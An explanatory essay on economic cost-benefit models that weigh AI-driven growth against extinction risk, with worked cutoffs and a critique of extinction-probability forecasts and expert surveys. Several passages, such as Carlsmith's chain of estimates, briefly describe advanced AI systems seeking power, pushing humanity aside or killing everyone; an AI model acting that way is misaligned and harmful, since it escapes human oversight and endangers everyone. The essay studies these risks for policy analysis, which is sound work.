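# Critiques of formal cost-benefit modeling of existential AI risk

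## How a model weighs AI's growth against human extinction

A growth-versus-extinction model is a formal economic model that weighs what advanced AI could add to people's consumption or lifespans against the probability that it kills everyone. Economists and philosophers have been building such models since 2023, and critics have disputed nearly every part of them. The central example is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. Jones asks under what conditions people should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI.

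AI researchers argue that if machines can produce new ideas, the number and quality of human researchers will no longer limit economic growth, which could speed up a great deal. Many of the same researchers warn that a system smarter than people, with different goals, could push humanity aside or destroy it. In slides for a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones adds a more ordinary route to disaster, in which a person uses AI to design a lethal virus. The model includes a probability that everyone dies and a benefit if they survive, without distinguishing between these routes.

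Cost-benefit analysis means measuring a decision's gains and losses in a common unit and going ahead if the gains are larger. A government considering a guardrail compares the construction cost with the deaths the guardrail would prevent, so it needs a dollar value for small reductions in the risk of death. US policymakers use about $10 million per expected death prevented. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, a misleading name because the figure measures what people would pay to reduce small risks, not what anyone would accept in order to die. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

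Nobody knows how AI will turn out, so the models also need a rule for choosing between gambles. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good a person's life is at a given level of consumption, meaning everything the person buys and uses in a year. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In Jones's model, the choice is made by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximize total expected welfare. Economists use the planner to work out what would be best by some stated standard before asking whether markets or governments would deliver it.

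### Choosing how long to run the AI

In Jones's simple model, society can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from today's level c₀ to c₀·exp(gT). Each year of running also carries a probability δ of extinction, so the chance of surviving the whole run is exp(−δT). To simplify the arithmetic, Jones assumes that society faces the extinction risk for the entire run on the first day and, if it survives, moves straight to the higher level of consumption and stays there forever. T therefore represents how intensively society uses the AI more than a date, and the lecture summary by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, suggests thinking of it as "years of use".

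The planner picks T to make this quantity as large as possible:

exp(−δT) × N × u(c₀·exp(gT)) / ρ

Here N is the number of people, u is each person's yearly utility, and ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the model reduces the weight of future welfare. Being dead counts as zero utility.

To see where the planner stops, consider one more year of running. With probability δ that year destroys everything, a loss of u(c) per person. If all goes well, consumption rises by a fraction g, and the extra is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption, the value of a little more of it. The planner goes on as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss and stops where they are equal, which is where

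v(c) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of the person's own consumption. The population N and the discount rate ρ have both dropped out. A bigger population or a longer future has more to lose from extinction, but in this setup it also has more to gain from being rich, in exactly the same proportion. (The discount rate returns once growth takes time, as it does in Jones's other model.)

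Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life. A value of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left works out to about $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He sets g at 10 percent a year, five times the rate at which American incomes have grown over the past century and a half, and says this gives AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries 1 percent and 2 percent a year for δ, and describes both values as "completely made up".

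With δ at 1 percent, g/δ is 10. A year of life is worth only 6 today, so the planner switches the AI on and leaves it on until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ: how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The family of functions Jones uses is

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1, and u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) otherwise.

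Jones includes the constant ū so that living is better than being dead, and for each γ sets it so that v equals 6 for today's average American.

When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic: every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and v(c) is ū + log c. Raising v(c) from 6 to 10 requires log c to rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. At 10 percent growth a year, that takes 40 years. With a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67 percent. A planner with log utility therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for a two-in-three chance of a world 55 times richer. For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

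If the yearly risk doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the ratio g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and the planner never turns the AI on. The threshold is 10%/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones points out that any reasonable range of uncertainty about δ includes both 1 and 2 percent. The model provides no way to determine whether the actual risk is above or below the threshold.

In the log case, Jones's formula has another odd implication, which he does not dwell on. The planner accepts a higher total risk of extinction as the AI gets safer. That total depends on δ × T, which equals 1 − 6δ/g with log utility and so rises as δ falls. If the yearly danger falls from 1 percent to half a percent, the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total chance of extinction rises from 33 to 50 percent. As δ approaches zero, the accepted total approaches 63 percent. The planner runs the AI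 for longer because each added year carries little risk and log utility keeps rising with consumption, without limit.

Most economists would say that extra consumption eventually adds little or nothing to utility. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. If γ = 2 and today's average consumption is set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, and the planner stops the AI when this reaches 10, at c = 1.57. The planner therefore runs the AI for four and a half years, gaining a 57 percent rise in consumption and accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the run lasts 2.4 years and the risk is about 2 percent. A safer AI can still lead the planner to accept more total risk, though the effect is smaller than in the log case. With γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, cutting the yearly danger from 1 percent to half a percent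 raises the total risk from 4.4 to 5.3 percent. As the AI gets safer still, the total peaks at about 5.4 percent, whatever the growth rate, and then falls toward zero.

The same formulas imply that people in different circumstances should disagree about AI even if they agree about the danger. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would keep the AI on at any yearly risk below 4 percent; someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would want it off above 0.8 percent. Jones concludes that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), he also suggests that the entrepreneurs who design these systems may tolerate more risk than the average person does.

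The simple model assumes that nothing grows without AI, which tilts it toward using AI. Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends Jones's paper for readers outside economics in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In this version, the economy grows at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and the risk is spread over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, these changes reduce the best running time for the AI from 37 years to 15.

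### One gamble and its cutoff

Jones's other model has ordinary growth built in from the start. It also gets rid of the need to guess δ, by asking a different question. The planner now faces a single yes-or-no choice. If society adopts the AI, then with probability δ every human dies immediately; if they survive, they have faster growth forever, and possibly longer lives. If society declines, growth carries on at its usual rate. The model's output is the cutoff risk, δ*, the highest one-time extinction probability at which the planner still says yes. Writing U₀ for welfare without AI and U₁ for welfare with a successful AI, the planner adopts when (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so that

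δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

Whoever uses the model can then bring their own estimate of the danger and compare it with the cutoff.

One version of this model is simple enough to solve by hand. It makes a convenient reference case because most objections to the model change one of its numbers. It sets γ at 2, the value of a year of life at 6, and growth at 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it. The effective discount rate is 2 percent. Half of that is plain discounting of the future, net of births, and half is mortality of 1 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years.

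Utility per year is 7 − 1/c, as before. Welfare is the sum of that stream over all future years, discounted at 2 percent, and it splits into two pieces. A constant 7 per year, discounted at 2 percent, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. From this one subtracts the stream 1/c, which begins at 1 and shrinks at the rate at which consumption grows, and whose discounted sum is 1/(0.02 + g). So welfare, per person alive at the start, is

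U = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

With 2 percent growth, the amount subtracted is 1/0.04 = 25, so welfare is 325. With 10 percent growth, it is 1/0.12 = 8.3, so welfare is 341.7. If AI brought infinite consumption at once, which is how Jones models a technological singularity, nothing would be subtracted and welfare would be 350. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent, for AI with 10 percent growth, and 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent, for the singularity.

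| Path in the reference case | Welfare | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 325 | n/a |
| AI, 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI, infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI, 10% growth, mortality halved | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| AI, infinite consumption, mortality halved | 466.7 | 30.4% |

Even infinite wealth raises the cutoff only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because welfare in the model has a ceiling. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, welfare would be 6/0.02 = 300. Infinite wealth could add only 50 to this, and ordinary 2 percent growth already supplies 25 of the 50, so AI can add at most the other 25. For the same reason, the exact growth rate under AI matters less than one might think. With 4 percent growth instead of 10, the cutoff is 2.5 percent, and with 30 percent growth it is 6.3 percent.

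Jones has not since adopted the 10 percent figure as a forecast. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he still thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, to hold the acceleration back. In the accompanying slides, he sums up his simulations by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". Slower acceleration would make the gain from AI smaller than in the reference case, which would lower the cutoff.

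The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk depends far more on the curvature of utility, γ, than on growth. With γ at 1.01, which is very close to log utility, the working paper's cutoff is 35 percent for 10 percent growth and 93 percent for the singularity. With γ at 3, the cutoffs are 1.9 and 2.6 percent. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so the planner will accept any risk short of certain extinction to get infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and considers it another reason to use γ above 1, as much of the economic literature does.

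The cutoff rises sharply if AI also lengthens lives. An AI that can raise growth to 10 percent might also cure cancer and heart disease, so Jones assumes it halves the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. In the reference case, the effective discount rate then falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Welfare becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

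Nearly all of that jump comes from the lower death rate. If growth stays at 2 percent and AI only halves mortality, the cutoff is still about 26 percent. Jones's explanation is that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as extinction risk. The model's utility function limits how much welfare extra money can add, but that limit doesn't apply to extra years of life. A person who cares only about being alive next year would accept AI if it reduced their risk of dying from disease by more than it added in extinction risk. The planner also counts the welfare of additional people, because the population grows when deaths fall and the birth rate stays the same.

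Some of the cutoffs changed between the 2023 working paper and the journal article. Jones's 2025 slides on the published version give the same 33 percent for log utility, but 2 percent or less for γ of 2 or 3, and 25 percent once AI halves mortality, so the reference case's 4.9 and 29 percent belong to the working paper. Houlden, who worked from a revised draft, says the main change is that the planner's discounting of future generations is now separate from individuals' discounting of their own later years. He also derives the 25 percent. Someone who discounts the future at 1 percent a year and faces a 1 percent annual death rate has a life worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or 66.7, and giving up a quarter of that leaves 50. The published cutoffs are therefore lower than the reference case's for economic gains alone and only slightly lower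 for longer lives, but the pattern that critics argue about is the same in both versions.

### Later models

Three later works have also drawn criticism. In the paper behind the 2025 slides, Jones considers how much to spend on making AI safer, rather than whether to use it. He assumes that AI and the growth it brings will arrive regardless, with a one-time risk of extinction, and that a planner decides what share of this period's income to give up to reduce that risk. Jones compares the problem with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and concludes that current spending on AI safety is probably much too low.

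In *The Economics of p(doom)*, published in *Economic Modelling*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) assume that AI can do every economically valuable task better than people and has taken over the main decisions. They compare welfare across several possible futures, from abundance under a benevolent AI to immediate or delayed extinction. They ask how much extinction risk a planner would tolerate for faster growth and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal, and may prefer not to develop the technology if the risk cannot be eliminated. In their model, the expected gains from abundance can outweigh the loss from extinction only if the utility function has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk.

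In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) looks for the best date to develop AI that far exceeds human abilities, judged only by the interests of people who already exist. He leaves aside which date would make extinction least likely, and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Where critics take hold of the model

Jones's two models have the same basic structure. The economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote it as a single line in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides on the 2025 paper. In Lashkari's version, one chooses the action that maximizes the sum of two terms: the probability of catastrophe times the utility of catastrophe, and the probability of no catastrophe times the utility of carrying on. Lashkari admired the paper's boldness but questioned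 most of the terms in the line, and other critics have done much the same.

Critics start with the probability of extinction, δ, because the whole exercise compares it with a cutoff. Jones made up his values for δ, and critics doubt that expert surveys or any other method can supply better ones. The welfare function depends on the curvature of utility, the discount rate and whose interests count, which look like technical settings but are largely ethical choices. Critics also object to the price the model puts on extinction. That price is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones grants that many people feel the two are very different, and that taking this feeling seriously could lower the cutoffs.

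In the model, either everyone dies or everyone prospers. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that people survive, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power in a few hands. The model also has only one decision-maker, whereas several companies and governments are competing to develop AI, and none of them would bear all the harm it risks causing. The planner in the cutoff model makes a single, permanent decision, but real decision-makers can wait, learn and spend money on safety in the meantime. Jones acknowledges this omission and suggests that calculations like his apply once waiting no longer reduces the danger.

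A less obvious assumption is that a single decision to use AI brings both the growth and the danger. Jones thinks the two are correlated because an AI powerful enough to transform the economy could also destroy it. If society can get much of the benefit from systems that carry little of the danger, then the model gives the planner the wrong set of options.

Finally, critics worry that readers will take the model's cutoff of 4.9 percent for a finding about how much risk of extinction is acceptable. Jones told SIEPR that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive, and the working paper presents the models as a way to see how the answer changes with the assumptions. But the cutoff is easy to repeat without the values of γ, v and g that produced it.

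## Whether the probability of extinction can be measured

Jones's simple model needs a value for δ, and its answer reverses somewhere between a yearly risk of 1 percent and one of 2 percent. The cutoff model leaves δ out, but anyone who wants to act on the result has to supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that nobody can. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a skeptic only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking for trust in his or her judgment. They think all three fail for extinction by AI. They object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, but not to scholars or companies making them. In a liberal democracy, a government owes people a justification before restricting what they do, and it cannot give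 one if the forecaster has none.

Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their frequency to be a guide. A car insurer has records of thousands of drivers, and choosing a different class might shift its estimate by 20 percent. Geopolitical forecasters have more latitude in choosing a class. No country had left the eurozone as of 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could still be classed with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, proposed classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that choosing any reference class involves some judgment, but they think these provide no information about the main uncertainties, which are whether someone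 will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

Deducing the probability of extinction requires a theory good enough to make up for the lack of past cases. Asteroids are the one existential risk where this more or less works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. Even so, two published estimates of the chance of extinction by asteroid over the next century are 1 in a million and 1 in 300 million. The danger from AI depends on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

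The nearest substitute for a measured probability of extinction is a chain of conditional guesses. Hadshar, who wrote up several such estimates with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a well-known chain by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He gave 65 percent to powerful planning systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80 percent to strong incentives to deploy them, 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to build than superficially attractive ones, and 65 percent to some deployed systems then seeking power with very damaging results. The product is about 14 percent, and Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 percent. The multiplication is sound and the chain shows where people disagree, but each factor is a judgment, and halving any one of them halves the result.

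The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher gave an intermediate figure of more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

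### The tournament of 2022

The most careful attempt to improve estimates of extinction risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar fields. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within about two years. Both groups made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organizers paid prizes for persuasive reasoning.

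Nobody can wait until 2100 to hand out prizes, so for the long-range questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring: they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast. They defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
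| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The medians leave out most of the disagreement. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more for 2100, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile across both groups was just under one in a million and the 95th was 37 percent, about 400,000 times as high.

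Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other's views. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organizers had hoped for convergence and didn't get it. The organizers then tried again with two smaller groups, one worried about AI (20 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100) and one skeptical (0.12 percent). They asked the groups to find questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by about one point.

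Narayanan and Kapoor find the participants' written reasons more informative than their numbers. Skeptics noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down remote villages in Papua New Guinea. Others answered that an AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of. These arguments are reasonable, but any thoughtful person might make them, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters were not drawing on any special evidence or model.

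How people joined and how they were asked also seem to have affected the answers. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to some awkward figures in the full report. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that worries a lot about AI, against 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, against a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was 2 percent when people answered in percentages. When they filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of dying by lightning, it was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. One of the institute's employees expected a much weaker effect among people who handle probabilities for a living.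 That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be far larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

### Whether a track record can identify the better forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that a forecaster's past accuracy is not a good reason to trust an estimate of a rare risk that the forecaster cannot explain.

Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take to be 95 percent sure that F will outperform G?

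How much better forecaster F scores than forecaster G depends on the scoring rule. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same except that G never goes below a floor ε, here 0.01. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The Brier rule penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F and G differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. On those events, G's expected loss exceeds F's by an average of about ε/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε²/3 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, F's lead is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic rule and ε³/3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier rule.

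Chance variation in scores easily hides a lead of that size. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a typical error of √(0.1/N). F's lead is detectable only if it exceeds this error, which requires N on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier rule. If ε is 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic rule and a trillion for the Brier rule. The Brier rule needs more because it squares differences between probabilities, which makes small differences much smaller. The difference between 1 percent and one in a million worsens G's expected score by at most 0.0001.

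The calculation is right, but it assumes that F and G answer different questions, so F may have drawn an unluckier set. If both answer the same questions, they score the same on 99 percent of them, most of the effect of luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If the organizers ask only about rare events, about 1,000 questions are enough, because G's forecasts then imply that ten of the events will happen and F's imply about five. A forecaster who says 1 percent for one-in-a-million events is even easier to detect, because if the risk were truly 1 percent, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one such event in 300 questions.

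Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they call the systematic overestimation of rare risks undetectable. Scoring a forecaster on a thousand questions about rare events could reveal it. But their argument needs only the narrower claim that forecasters can't be scored this way on extinction itself. The questions would have to concern events that happen often enough to count, such as bank failures or reactor accidents. The reference class problem then returns, because skill at forecasting bank failures may not carry over to AI.

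Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to err high. Such rules reward reporting the mean of the values one considers possible, and a single high value can dominate a mean. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the risk is one in a million, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent, should report about 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median might be closer to what such a person believes. For Jones's cutoff model, though, the mean is the right input. The planner multiplies welfare by 1 − δ, so a planner who is unsure about δ should make the same choice as one who is certain that δ equals its mean.

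Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by scoring participants on how well they predict other participants' forecasts. Those who did best at this gave lower risks of extinction by AI before 2100. The median was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). But superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts. Their skill at predicting each other's forecasts is therefore weak evidence that they can predict the future.

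### Forecasts and surveys since the tournament

*What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by then. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

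This counts against the advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that anyone who does use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that assumed no change. These results don't show that the experts are right about extinction, because the institute found only near-zero correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risks.

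Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different group, which the website AI Digest recruited mostly through X and its newsletter. These forecasters tended to think an AI catastrophe fairly likely, and their median forecasts of 2025 benchmark results were close to the actual results. This is some evidence that worried people can forecast AI progress well, but very little evidence about what AI will do once it is capable enough to kill everyone, since people who agree about AI progress can differ a hundredfold on how likely such an AI is to do so.

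The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The superforecasters have caught up with the experts in their forecasts of AI capabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work for a comparable cost. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, but progress may still be faster than they expect. The median expert expected the best AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The testing organization METR measured 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open.

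The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert panel's forecasts of catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The chance of extinction should be lower, since most catastrophes of that size leave most people alive. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction. Applying that ratio to the 10 percent forecast gives a 2.5 percent chance of extinction, but this is a guess, because the panel was forecasting only catastrophe.

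Survey results can also be misdescribed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would pick each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, at the end of 2030. The panel's first report presented some of the resulting figures as the probabilities that respondents gave to the scenarios themselves. After readers pointed out the difference, the institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

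Larger surveys of AI researchers have the opposite problem, because each of their many respondents gives the questions little thought. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In the journal version, they report that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was asked. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have faulted the survey for non-response bias, since the researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method against such criticisms, and in October 2025 it still listed the results of the 2024 round as forthcoming. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the field attracts people who believe AI can change the world, and that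 such people are more inclined to see a serious danger in it. Unfamiliarity with AI safety might bias the answers in the other direction. Field found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the field's basic ideas, and Growiec and Prettner read the survey as showing that this explains part of the disagreement.

The most recent survey is about policy more than probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher could hold that view at an extinction risk of 20 percent or 1 percent, or because of a different worry, so nobody can infer δ from it. The surveys do show that concern is widespread among people who know the technology, which is a good reason to take the question seriously, but they are a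 poor way to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk.

### A probability that depends on what people decide

Even if all these people had agreed on a number, it might be the wrong one for the cutoff model, where δ is the chance of extinction if society adopts the AI. The tournament's participants forecast extinction without assuming adoption, so their estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI or that governments regulate it well. Hadshar's summary of their reasoning lists successful regulation and human self-defense among the arguments for low estimates.

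After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. Among the AI experts, it rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median is therefore below the reference case's cutoff of 4.9 percent on one reading of δ and above it on the other. The two groups also disagree about more than dates, because a sixfold gap remains when both assume the same date.

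A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that AI risk has no baseline from which to estimate it. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, people would try to divert it and might well succeed, but it would be absurd to conclude that the risk is close to zero and that nobody need pay for the diversion. Analysts avoid this mistake by estimating the risk without any human response. In climate policy, for example, they can compare a world that cuts emissions with one that makes no effort to. This method fails for AI, which would not exist without human activity. Nor can analysts hold safety constant while capabilities grow, because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product that works. The commenter concludes that the probabilistic approach to AI risk is entirely useless.

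A planner can compare policies without a baseline probability of extinction, provided there is a probability for each option under consideration. Forecasters can estimate how likely extinction is if companies carry on under present rules, and how likely it is if governments license the largest training runs. But a value for δ, the probability of extinction, is incomplete unless it specifies a policy. Published estimates are also unstable as inputs, since a government that believes a figure of 10 percent and acts on it may make the figure wrong.

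Conditional forecasts also need careful interpretation. The expert panel's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress reflects more than speed, because a world in which AI advances rapidly might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition. The institute says only that its scenarios partially identify the added risk.

### What unreliable numbers are still good for

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that a probability for a one-off event can be meaningful. Elections, invasions and court rulings are in some sense unique, yet someone who forecasts several hundred of them can show skill if about 70 percent of the events they rate at 70 percent happen. Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI extinction forecasts lack a justification and a way to be checked, though they allow that this could in principle change.

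Forecasters have replied that the alternative to numbers is vagueness, since everyone who discusses AI policy makes claims about the future and words like "negligible" mean very different things to different people. Numbers also let others see when a view changes. In December 2021 the prediction site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, an event without much of a reference class. Its users' combined forecast was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by February 11. Newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides when the invasion came on February 24. On this view, tracking such changes is part of the purpose of forecasting, so it is not a flaw that a repeat of the tournament would give different results, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain.

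The Ukraine case shows that forecasters can make useful predictions about events with few precedents. But those forecasters could watch troop movements, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. People forecasting extinction by 2100 have no agreed indicator comparable to troop movements. Participants in the institute's follow-up study spent weeks looking for one and found little that would change their forecasts.

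A better reply is that unreliable estimates also undermine the critics' own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and several readers asked how they could know that. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01 percent or 10 percent, nobody can tell that it is low or that a restriction would raise it. One reader cited an old thought experiment in which people receive a reliable but vague message that aliens will arrive in 20 years. They would have no reference class or theory for estimating the risk, but it would still be foolish to make no preparations.

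Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate some of this in a note on the burden of proof. They write that people who want the state to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, and that people who oppose restrictions have no equal duty. This is a respectable political principle, and it explains why they prefer policies that would help even if the risk is tiny. But it is a rule about who has to argue first, and it doesn't help a planner estimate δ. Someone who thinks a company should have to prove its product safe before exposing everyone to it would put the burden on the other side, given the same evidence.

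### Comparing the estimates with a cutoff

Solving for a cutoff, as Jones and Growiec and Prettner do, is appealing because the economist needs no forecast and a reader can see at once whether the exact value of δ matters. To test this approach, the table compares three of the working paper's cutoffs with the estimates people give. All three cutoffs assume 10 percent growth under AI.

| Estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 | γ = 3, cutoff 1.9% | γ = 2, cutoff 4.9% | γ = 2 and mortality halved, cutoff 29% |
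|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 0.38% | use AI | use AI | use AI |
| AI experts' median, 3% | don't | use AI | use AI |
| AI experts' median if general AI arrives by 2070, 6% | don't | don't | use AI |
| AI experts' upper quartile, 12% | don't | don't | use AI |

(The match is rough. The forecasts spread the danger over decades, whereas the model's planner faces it all at once, and a later extinction costs the planner less.)

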